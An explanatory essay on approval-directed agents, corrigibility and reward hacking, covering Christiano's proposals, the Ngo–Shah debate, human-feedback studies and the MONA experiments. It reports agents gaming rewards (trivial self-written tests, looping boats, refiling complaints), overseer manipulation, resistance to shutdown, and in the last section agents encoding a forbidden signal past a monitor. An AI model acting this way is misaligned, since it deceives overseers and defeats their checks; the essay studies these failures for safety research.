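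A year later he nevertheless preferred to have the agent learn from examples, because engineers could build that with existing methods. But real people then have to do the reflecting, perhaps for a week at a time, so the agent learns from an overseer who has much less time to think than the imaginary one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) why a capable agent needs a learned substitute for the overseer. (IDA is Christiano's scheme for training such agents in stages.) One person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year. An AI system doing a lot of work might need billions or trillions of judgements, more than anyone could hire people to make. The substitute's judgement may differ from the real person's, and Byrnes regards what happens then as an open problem.

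### No goal fixed in advance

Christiano claimed several advantages for this design, the first being that designers can postpone difficult decisions. A goal-directed agent may never correct a mistaken goal, or a mistake in less obvious choices such as its initial beliefs or how it treats tiny chances of enormous payoffs. An approval-directed agent in an unforeseen situation estimates what its overseer would approve of, so its designers don't have to decide beforehand. If she would approve of repairing a flaw in its design, it makes the repair. It may even replace her with a better-informed overseer, and Christiano hoped that simple agents and simple overseers could improve together in this way.

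This works only if the early overseers approve of such changes and recognise real improvements. An overseer with poor judgement could keep a bad design in place or approve a worse one. The designers must also commit to a definition of "the overseer" and "upon reflection". Christiano accepts that both are hard to define but argues that goal-directed designs face the same difficulties. That is true of an agent whose goal is whatever people would want after reflection, but not of one that just counts complaints.

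### Accepting correction and shutdown

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose the shop's owner presses "stop" while her assistant is rewriting the address form, and the assistant believes it would serve her better by finishing. A goal-directed assistant may carry on, as Omohundro's argument suggests. An approval-directed assistant estimates how she would rate stopping and carrying on, and her pressing the button makes it easy to guess that she would rate stopping higher. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) emphasises that this needs no special machinery or "delicately balanced incentives". Any exceptions would depend on the owner's judgment, given what the assistant knew. She might, for example, want it to carry on if stopping halfway would delete her orders.

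Christiano thinks the agent needs only a rough idea of its overseer. Even with little knowledge of people, it can guess that they don't want a machine to lie to them or kill them. An agent with a roughly correct picture of its overseer will ask questions and accept correction, which will improve the picture. In his Arbital post on act-based agents, he compares acceptable behaviour to a massive crater around the right behaviour, where an agent landing anywhere inside ends up in the same place. He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and correction happens to serve them. A small difference in values could turn that agent against its overseer.

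Two critics doubted this, and their objections appear in the comments on the post. By Christiano's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, worried that the agent might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but have a slightly wrong idea of utility. It might then predict that its users would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano replied that this would be a "comically bad" prediction, and that a good predictor should at least detect its own uncertainty.

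Ryan Carey's objection is probably the stronger one. He wrote that the argument may hold for actions similar to those people take, but that an agent optimising over all possible actions can find strange ones whose predicted ratings are far too high. This can happen even if the predictor is very good on average, for the same reason that the best-looking of 1,000 plans tends to be overrated. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano treats the predictor's reliability as a separate problem. He thinks the most plausible solution is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that fool the predictor and training it on them. He concedes that an agent's learned willingness to accept correction offers no protection if the learning is unreliable.

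An agent could also try to change the overseer instead of pleasing her. Byrnes takes up a suggestion by Abram Demski, whose *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes agents that assess future plans with their current utility function, and so have no incentive to tamper with it. An approval-directed agent similarly assesses plans by the overseer's current approval. If it brainwashed her, she would approve next month, but she finds that plan appalling now, so the agent rates it poorly.

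Byrnes compares this to a man who admires someone for her honesty. He wants her good opinion, but he dislikes the idea of winning it with a lie, because he can imagine what she would think of the lie. This suggests that a generally intelligent agent can have such a motive. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe AI design.

### Careless overseers

If Hugh is apathetic and rates Arthur's proposals after a quick glance, Christiano expects Arthur to become "lackadaisical" but not hostile. At the shop, a bored owner might give 0.7 to anything that sounds reasonable, and her assistant would send bland apologies and leave the address form alone. She would probably notice that it wasn't achieving much. The assistant has no reason to hide the problem unless she would approve of hiding it. An agent with a badly worded goal does have a reason to hide the problem, because it can better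 achieve that goal if nobody corrects it.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to other mistakes. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence is wasted, and the designers can fix that by trial and error. He worried about one exception, an agent that by mistake predicts the ratings of some other intelligent overseer with its own aims. That overseer would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the error and fix it. But Christiano thought a flawed attempt to specify Hugh was unlikely to produce another mind of Hugh's ability.

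His argument is most convincing if a careless overseer's mistakes are mild and scattered. But a bored owner might rate hiding the complaints link 0.9 if the assistant described it as "simplifying the menu", and the agent would then choose that action over all the bland ones. Experiments are needed to show whether overseers make such mistakes and whether training finds them.

### Whose decision theory?

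Christiano also claimed that approval-directed designs needn't commit to a decision theory, a rule for how a rational agent should choose. The main theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, where you can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted you would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise.

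*Evidential* decision theory treats your choice as evidence about the prediction. If you take only the opaque box, you can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If you take both, you can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that your decision is evidence about your decision rule, which the predictor used to make the prediction. *Causal* decision theory counts only what your choice causes. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, even a causal theorist might take only the opaque box if she thought she could be a simulation run by the predictor, because her choice might then cause the million to be there.

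A goal-directed agent needs a formula for the expected value of the world given an action, and decision theories disagree about what "given" means. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* proposed leaving that question to the overseer. The agent would instead predict how good she would judge the action to be, and she could work out her answer to the question while she reflects.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, tested this idea mathematically. In his model, the overseer knows everything the agent knows and rates an action by its expected utility. She can calculate this evidentially, as E[U | a], the expected utility given that the agent took action a, or causally, as E[U | do(a)], the expected utility if something outside the situation set the action to a. The agent uses its own decision theory to maximise the rating. Oesterheld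 proved whether the overseer's theory or the agent's determines the agent's action.

| What the overseer sees | How she calculates ratings | What a causal agent takes | What an evidential agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the action | Causally | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Only the action | Evidentially | Opaque box | Opaque box |
| The money | Either way | Both boxes | Opaque box |

When the overseer sees only the action, an evidential overseer rates taking only the opaque box at 900,000 and taking both boxes at 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the opaque box contains the million rates these choices at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's choice causes the rating, so causal and evidential agents agree on how to get the higher one. When the overseer sees the money, she rates the amount and learns nothing more from the action. The agent then faces the original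 problem and has to solve it using its own decision theory.

Christiano was therefore right about the agent, as long as the overseer doesn't observe what the action led to. Oesterheld notes that the 2014 post had already mentioned this result without proving it. But the decision theory implicit in the overseer's ratings still determines the agent's behaviour. A human overseer can easily revise that theory by thinking again, but if the overseer is a program with a fixed formula for expected utility, its designers have chosen a decision theory, even if unintentionally.

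A causal overseer has to give either ratings she thinks are inaccurate or ratings that encourage the wrong choice by her standards. Once the agent has acted, she agrees that the evidential formula gives the most accurate estimate of the money it has won. But if she bases her ratings on that formula, the agent will take only the opaque box, which she thinks is a mistake.

The theories probably agree in most situations, as Oesterheld acknowledges, but they may disagree more often for software, because many copies of one program can run at once and each copy's choice is evidence about what the others will do. His proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and he left open which theory, if any, describes trained systems. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later studied that question for algorithms that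 learn action values.

Oesterheld recommends that designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer get her ratings before she makes any new observations of the world. This makes her ratings less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the action and its results, the designers have to make sure that her decision theory and the agent's agree.

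## How approval differs from reward

One can turn any reward function into an approval function that leads to the same behaviour, and vice versa, provided the ratings are fixed and the agent can't influence them. An overseer who considers an action's later effects when she rates it is estimating something very like an action value, so mathematically, an approval-directed agent is a goal-directed one whose overseer does the planning. But real feedback contains mistakes, and approval and reward may go wrong in different ways even if they are equivalent when perfect.

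### Turning one into the other

Let M(s, a) be the overseer's rating of action a in state s. Suppose some reward function captures exactly what she wants, and she sets M(s, a) equal to the action value Q(s, a) for that reward. The best policy always takes the action with the highest Q, so an agent that picks the highest-rated action acts optimally without looking ahead. Adding the same amount to every rating in a state wouldn't change the agent's choice, because it only compares the actions available there.

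To go the other way, take any ratings M and a discount rate γ below 1, and define the reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state the action leads to and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the next state is uncertain, the formula uses the expected maximum, and if the episode ends, the maximum counts as zero. Optimal action values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which makes an action worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

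Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

If you substitute M for Q, the two discounted terms cancel and leave M = M. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, so M is the optimal action value for the reward R. An agent that maximises the return from R therefore prefers the same actions as one that picks the action with the highest rating.

Suppose the shop's assistant can be in three states: the website has the old address form, a repaired draft is ready, or the job is finished. With γ at 0.9, the owner's ratings translate as follows.

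| State | Action | Next state | Approval M | Constructed reward R | Best return from this action on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old form | Draft a repair | Draft ready | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18 | 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9 |
| Old form | Send vouchers instead | Finished | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Draft ready | Publish the repair | Finished | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Draft ready | Delete the draft | Old form | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.71 | −0.71 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1 |

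The last column matches the ratings exactly, so both agents draft the repair and publish it. The constructed reward subtracts 0.71 when the assistant deletes the draft, which cancels most of the reward it could get by starting again.

Nobody would write down this reward without knowing the ratings first. It depends on what the assistant does as well as on the result. A true apology and a false one may leave a customer equally calm. A reward based only on the customer's mood has to treat them alike, but an overseer can rate the false one lower. Alex Turner, who proved the theorems on power-seeking, made a similar point in 2020 and added that the equivalence alone doesn't show that an agent will seek power. An agent that acts on random scores also maximises some reward function, but that is no reason to expect it to seek power.

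### Equal bounds, different mistakes

Suppose every reward is wrong by at most ε. The error in any policy's return is then at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overestimate the policy it chooses by that much and underestimate the best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

Now suppose the overseer's ratings differ from the true action values by at most ε. If she overrates one action by ε and underrates the best one by ε, the agent can choose an action that is worse by 2ε. Even if this happens at every step, the discounted losses again add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 in both cases.

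If anything, these bounds favour reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, action values can range from 0 to 100. An error of 0.01 is a hundredth of the scale for rewards but only a ten-thousandth of the scale for action values. If an overseer's ratings are off by a hundredth of their scale, ε is 1 and the bound is 200, which is more than the agent could lose.

The case for approval has to rest on where the large errors are and whether the agent has a reason to look for them, which the bounds ignore. Suppose a setting breaks the shop's complaints counter, so that it reads zero from then on. The assistant's reward is 1 a day with a broken counter and 0.5 a day for honest work. At a γ of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 100 with the broken counter and 50 for honest work. A reward-maximising assistant would go without any reward for up to 68 days to reach that setting.

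Suppose instead that the owner rates actions, and that once the counter is broken she overrates everything the assistant does by the same amount. Her mistake doesn't change what an approval-directed assistant does after the counter is broken, because its options keep the same ranking. It also gives the assistant no reason to break the counter, unless she overrates that step too. She might well do that if she rates the step by imagining how good things will look afterwards.

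### The argument between Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, argued about this in 2020. Ngo criticised proposals to train myopic agents, with γ at zero, on an overseer's approval, because he thought this made training much harder for no clear gain in safety. An overseer who must rate actions in advance has to foresee every method she wants the agent to learn. AlphaGo's developers only had to reward it for winning, and Ngo estimated that the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. He used the translation between M and R to argue that any approval function has a reward function with the same incentives. He also pointed out that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking, a point Shah accepted.

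Shah also conceded that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable, and that rating actions in advance is a serious handicap if people can specify the reward correctly. But he thought people usually can't specify it correctly, and that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring option, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards give an agent reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off, but approval does so only if the overseer thinks those are the right things to do.

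Shah gave the example of an agent that OpenAI had trained on the score of a boat racing game. The agent learned to drive in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Shah argued that a person rating its actions wouldn't have approved of this. He admitted that a person handing out the rewards by hand might also have prevented it, but he thought people were better at judging actions than at choosing numbers for an algorithm to add up.

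Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If its reward is the number of berries, it has the usual reasons to seek power. If a supervisor instead approves of each action to the extent that she expects it to lead to more berries, and her predictions are right, the agent also learns to seek power. Ngo accepted that many approval functions are harmless, but he thought the useful ones have to predict which actions lead to good outcomes, and that this brings back the danger of power-seeking.

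Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo responded that a supervisor who assigns rewards could penalise the same behaviour if she were equally able to notice it.

Ngo also doubted that approval prevents an agent from manipulating its supervisor. An agent might, for example, write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plan to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest, so she reads a forecast of the propaganda, is swayed by it, and rates the opening more highly. A vaguer forecast might protect her, but Ngo thought that a supervisor who can't predict the details of a later paragraph also can't teach an agent to build a rocket, because that requires knowing months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

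Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole run and then rate each action in it. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would make rating easier. For example, if the agent sends an email, the reply shows whether the email was good. But if the agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer about the state they lead to, she will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce the whole plan. Ngo concluded that one can't argue both that approval protects against such plans and that it lets the overseer look at the results.

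Turner agreed with Shah about how likely a disaster was, because a dangerous plan needs many steps and the overseer has to approve every one. Suppose a plan takes ten harmful steps and she has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each. If her mistakes are independent, the plan gets through once in ten billion times. Ngo objected that they aren't independent, because she judges every step by the same forecast of where it leads. If a single misunderstanding is behind all ten approvals, the plan gets through 10% of the time. In the same discussion, Abram Demski similarly thought that independent noise in an overseer's answers would do little harm, but that a wrong conclusion about human values could make a great many answers wrong.

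By the end, Shah and Ngo agreed on what divided them. Shah thought people can judge actions without estimating how good the consequences will be, and that they mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. He observed that most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and that they probably don't reach this judgment by comparing outcomes. Ngo thought people naturally think in terms of outcomes. Shah agreed that an overseer would probably have to focus on consequences if the agent was more intelligent than she was, but he expected overseers with enough help from AI systems to stay ahead of their agents. Ngo said the answer depended on how such help would work in practice, and that he needed to think about it more.

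Ngo's argument is strongest against an overseer who judges every action by forecasting a single quantity. The shop's owner isn't like that, since she would object to hiding the complaints link no matter how many complaints she expected this to prevent. She can apply this constraint of her own without predicting the result. But it protects her only when she recognises what the assistant is doing, and a person assigning rewards by hand could apply it too. Shah's claim that approval suits people better than reward is therefore important, and researchers had some evidence on it.

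### Praise makes poor wages

Most of this evidence comes from TAMER, the method Knox and Stone used to train their Tetris player, and from later work on its weaknesses. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes the method. People take a fraction of a second to react, so TAMER spreads each rating over the agent's last few actions. Because γ is zero, TAMER uses the rating it predicts for an action as the action value, and learning reduces to ordinary prediction from labelled examples.

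Other researchers had let agents add up later ratings as if they were rewards, but with unusually heavy discounting. Three earlier projects with human trainers had used a discount factor (γ) of 0.7 or 0.75, while designers who program a reward rarely set it below 0.9. Knox and Stone (2012) noticed this pattern and proposed an explanation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

People training an agent praise it more than they punish it. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them had trained Tetris-playing agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game, and still gave more praise than criticism. An agent that tries to maximize the total of such ratings can often find a loop of actions that earns praise on every round, which Knox and Stone call a "positive circuit". Reaching the goal ends the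 episode and therefore the praise, so the agent avoids the goal.

The assistant in the table above would do this if it treated the owner's ratings as rewards. Drafting and publishing the repair earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62. Repeatedly drafting and deleting it forever earns about 5.2, even though the owner rates each deletion only 0.1.

Knox and Stone first tested this explanation on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took models of 19 trainers' ratings and had agents maximise the predicted ratings at different discount rates (γ). When γ was 1, the car never reached the top within the time limit with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. When γ was 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. With every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode when γ was 1 than when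 it was 0.

Those trainers had taught agents that cared only about immediate ratings, and they might have rated far-sighted agents differently. In a second experiment, 42 people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, and each robot used the same γ in training and testing. Success still fell steadily as γ rose. Some people adapted, and at the highest values of γ most of them punished more than they praised. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of ratings (83%) contained a positive circuit.

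People might not notice the loops. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using virtual dogs that had to walk along a path to a house without stepping on the garden. Participants rated single moves on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of punishment and reward they thought a dog would like on balance. Based partly on these answers, the study found that 36 of 39 participants had created a loop that a treat-seeking dog would repeat instead of going to the house. One such loop led up the path and back through the garden, and earned an average of 1.2 points per lap, while the highest rating for a single move was 1.

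When participants trained a single dog that gradually improved, their praise for correct steps shrank but didn't disappear. After seven perfect days in a row, their total feedback for the lap through the garden was no longer clearly above zero, though they still praised correct steps on the path. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was right, not as a reward for it to maximise, and expect the learner to understand this.

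This supports Shah, since an approval-directed agent interprets ratings much as these participants meant them. But about 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 mostly rewarded any move onto a permitted square, including moves along the path in the wrong direction. With the second group's ratings, even an agent that chose the highest-rated move without adding up ratings could wander up and down the path.

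Far-sighted agents can also be made to work with praise. In 2014, Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with a robot that treated reaching the goal as a move back to the start, so finishing no longer cut off its praise. Robots with a γ of 0.99 then did at least as well as short-sighted ones, and they seemed to have learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training, 9 of 19 successfully trained robots with a γ of 0.99 found another way to the goal, while none with a γ below 0.9 did.

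Those numbers are small, but they fit Ngo's view that an agent can do things its overseer never rated if it understands the goal. The method relied on updating the value of every square many times a second, which is possible with 30 squares but not in most real tasks. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on squares near the robot, as practical algorithms tend to do, performance fell and excess praise became a problem again.

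### The same step, praised and punished

Translating between approval and reward assumes that each action in a given state has one fixed rating. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people's ratings also depend on how the agent behaved earlier. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. The dog's first two attempts were scripted to be bad, mediocre or good, depending on the participant's group. The third attempt was always mediocre. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the first step of the third attempt 9.8 on average if the earlier attempts had been bad, −18.3 if mediocre, and −10.8 if good.

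So people rate improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the agent currently does in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The shop owner first rated the three remedies 0.1 for hiding the link, 0.4 for vouchers and 0.9 for correcting the form. Vouchers are an improvement of 0.3 if the assistant has been hiding the link, but a drop of 0.5 if it has been correcting the form. Once the assistant always corrects the form, doing so again is no improvement and earns 0.

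This can mislead an agent that learns to predict ratings. V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so advantages rank the options correctly at any one moment. But an agent that learned a rating of 0.3 for vouchers early on and now gets 0 for the form may go back to vouchers. MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure in a real robot running TAMER. They taught it to stay still near a ball by praising it many times in quick succession. Later they praised it once for staying still, and it drove off. The single reward was lower than the rating TAMER had learned to predict, so the predicted rating for staying dropped below that for moving.

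MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating directly to make the action it refers to more or less likely, instead of learning to predict ratings. Even faint praise therefore always strengthens a behaviour. They prove that if the feedback equals the advantage, COACH settles on a policy that small changes can't improve. Using COACH, a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which teaching strategies the algorithm could use.

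An algorithm can fail when it receives a different kind of feedback from the one it expects. In a simulation in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a version of COACH learned a route across a grid whether the feedback consisted of rewards, correct actions or advantages. TAMER did badly when the feedback was plain reward, because an agent that treats reward as approval ignores everything that happens after the next step. This is the reverse of the positive circuits problem, in which an agent treats approval as reward.

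Shah cited the COACH experiments in his exchange with Ngo as evidence that people give better feedback when they evaluate actions than when they give rewards. Ngo answered that in such tasks the trainer already knows what the agent should do and only has to push it toward that. He agreed that approval is the more natural feedback there, but he was interested in agents that find strategies their overseers haven't thought of. For those agents, he expected outcomes to be much easier to judge than actions. No participant in the COACH experiments had to rate a plan they didn't understand, so the results provide little evidence about such agents.

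### Preferences between actions

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons instead of ratings. A person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the developers fit a model to these choices that gives each piece a score. The standard method assumes that people prefer the piece with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that people prefer the piece that departs less from the best behaviour available.

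Suppose an agent loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so under the standard assumption a viewer is equally likely to prefer either. Most people would surely choose the first. A second measure compares each clip with the best possible behaviour. By this measure, the steps towards the goal lose nothing and the steps away lose 4 points, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to return. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the second measure fitted human preferences better.

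If they are right, the scores that developers learn and call rewards are advantages, measured against the best policy instead of the agent's current one. Knox and colleagues prove that treating them as rewards is harmless if the scores are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so for any γ, no sequence of actions can total more than 0, and an agent reaches that total only by taking a best action every time. In the three-state example, drafting and publishing the repair both score 0, vouchers score −0.5 and deleting the draft scores −0.7. An assistant that adds up these scores gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions.

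But learned scores aren't exact, and small errors can bring the loops back. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small simulated worlds, using preferences that a program generated according to their theory. They compared an agent that added up the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and in 73 of these the researchers could tell from the most valuable loop which agent would do better. The agent that added up scores never finished its task if a loop had a positive total, even when it should have finished. It always finished if every loop had a negative total, even when it should have carried on.

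Knox and colleagues use this to explain a puzzling feature of how developers trained ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The developers learned a "reward" from comparisons between replies, then trained the model to maximise it one reply at a time, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This amounts to setting γ to zero, which is hard to justify if the scores are rewards that add up over a conversation, but makes sense if they are advantages, because the highest-scoring reply is then already the best one for the conversation as a whole. On this reading, the developers were training on something close to approval without calling it that, whereas MONA sets the horizon to a single step on purpose.

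## Training an agent on approval one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for agents that take many steps and may cheat without their overseers noticing. MONA trains the agent on each step using only that step's immediate feedback, but the overseer who rates the step considers its likely later effects.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn a high reward that none of them could earn alone. The shop's assistant might change the contact form so that it files complaints as "questions", and later stop answering them. MONA does not prevent *single-step* hacks, such as a flattering reply. Farquhar and colleagues think these are easier to catch, because one action gives an agent fewer ways to fool anyone. A long plan can also lead into situations that no person has seen before,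 where an overseer has little besides the score to judge by.

### What training adds up

Let R be the immediate reward for an action, V the expected later rewards, and A the overseer's approval, which is her estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action with the highest R + V. Purely myopic training uses R alone, and MONA uses R + A.

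Suppose the assistant earns nothing at first for either repairing the address form or refiling complaints as questions. The repair leads to later rewards of 6, while refiling leads to 12 because the complaints seem to disappear.

| First action | R | V | A | Ordinary training, R + V | Myopic training, R | MONA, R + A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the address form | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
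| File complaints as questions | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training teaches the assistant to refile complaints, myopic training teaches it nothing, and MONA teaches it to repair the form. MONA works here even if the owner doesn't suspect a trick, as long as she sees no particular use in refiling. If she thought refiling was a clever way to organise the mail and rated it 6, MONA would teach the assistant to refile.

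Rating each step is not enough. If ordinary training counted the owner's approval as well as the later rewards, refiling would still score higher, 12 to 11. Developers often do something similar, called *process supervision*, in which they score individual steps but train the agent on the sum of the scores. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this encourages a process that looks good and gets a high final reward, whether or not it is honest.

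Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. With a horizon of M steps, training adds up the next M rewards and then the overseer's approval of where they lead:

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹R_M + A

If M is 1, this is MONA. Unlike discounting, a horizon of M steps cuts off later rewards completely. With γ at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, but with M at 10 it counts for nothing. When M is more than 1, rewards beyond the horizon can still affect training indirectly. If M is 2, for example, the agent's reward over the next two steps depends on how it will act at the second, and training shapes that second action using a reward from the third. Farquhar and colleagues say these effects are hard to predict but probably milder than those of ordinary training.

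### Which states the agent has a reason to control

The main theorem about MONA uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward used to train the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from the action to the next state, from there to every later state, and from each state to a reward. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward.

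Under MONA, training counts only the reward and the approval for the present action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control that reward, that approval and the state its action leads to, but not any later state or reward. Refiling complaints still makes later rewards easier to earn, but those rewards don't affect how much training reinforces the refiling.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has a reason to win approval dishonestly, for instance by describing the refiling as better customer service. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a trained network may end up pursuing something else. Finally, it doesn't rule out that an agent stumbles on the first half of a hack because that half happens to look good, and then learns to exploit it.

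Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that a longer horizon makes an agent better at earning reward. For example, suppose an agent can go up, which earns 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, or down, which earns −1, 10 and −100. With a horizon of one step, it goes up and earns 91 in total. With a horizon of two steps, it compares −9 with 9, goes down and loses 91. With a horizon of three steps, it goes up again. Longer horizons usually help, but proving this would require assumptions about which environments are common.

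The MONA paper proves that its method can produce capable agents. Perfect approval leads to optimal behaviour, as the translation between approval and reward suggested. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the agent earns at least as much as the expert, because in every state it picks the action from which she would earn the most. An agent that imitated the expert could at best match her. Both results measure success by the reward the agent observes, which hacking inflates.

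### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote the code, and its reward depended on the share of those tests the code passed. The task represents situations where people rely on an agent to help evaluate its own work.

A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests. Its instructions were to give a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected answer correct, and 0.3 points if only one of these was true. The instructions included no criterion for whether the tests covered the problem. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, but ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for the code that followed.

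The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were making fewer obvious mistakes. After about 500, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the MONA agent sorted the list, but one ordinary agent tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points because long code was penalized. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on functions that always returned the same value.

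Ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they had written themselves, but MONA agents did much better on tests the researchers had held back. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, so MONA agents avoided the hack despite having come across it.

Some of this set-up was artificial. Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was "a bad programmer" and should write "an incorrect solution". Google had already trained Gemini heavily on similar problems, so without this prompt the model had no room to improve. They report that without it, ordinary training still produced the hack, but MONA taught the model nothing new. The prompt therefore explains why the MONA agents visibly got better at coding, but not why the ordinary agents cheated. In their own summary of the work, the researchers say they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make hacking appear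 with simple training and be easy to see.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's developers, Daniel Filan asked why MONA agents didn't write trivial tests too. If the rater checks only correctness, ten copies of a trivial test score as high as ten varied ones, and might score higher because varied tests are harder to get right. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one 0.3, ten correct copies average 1, while ten varied tests with two wrong answers average (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.86.

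Lindner answered that if trivial and thorough tests score the same, MONA doesn't push the model towards trivial ones, and the model doesn't start out writing them. He also suspected that the rater gave thorough tests higher scores despite its instructions, and thought this was probably the main reason for the result. The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considered a bias towards thorough tests realistic, because a person who can't judge tests well would still find ten identical ones strange. He expected the first step of a real hack to usually look at least slightly worse than honest work.

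Filan thought that if the two looked equally good, a lot would depend on what the model tried first. Since both methods used the same rater, the experiment is good evidence that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to write bad tests. It is weaker evidence that one-step training keeps the tests good, because that result may have depended on the rater considering more than it was told to.

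### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the second experiment, the same model first summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, penalised any mention or hint of nationality in the summary.

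A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that relied on cash flow alone could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The five MONA agents averaged roughly 0.4. The five ordinary agents scored almost perfectly, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

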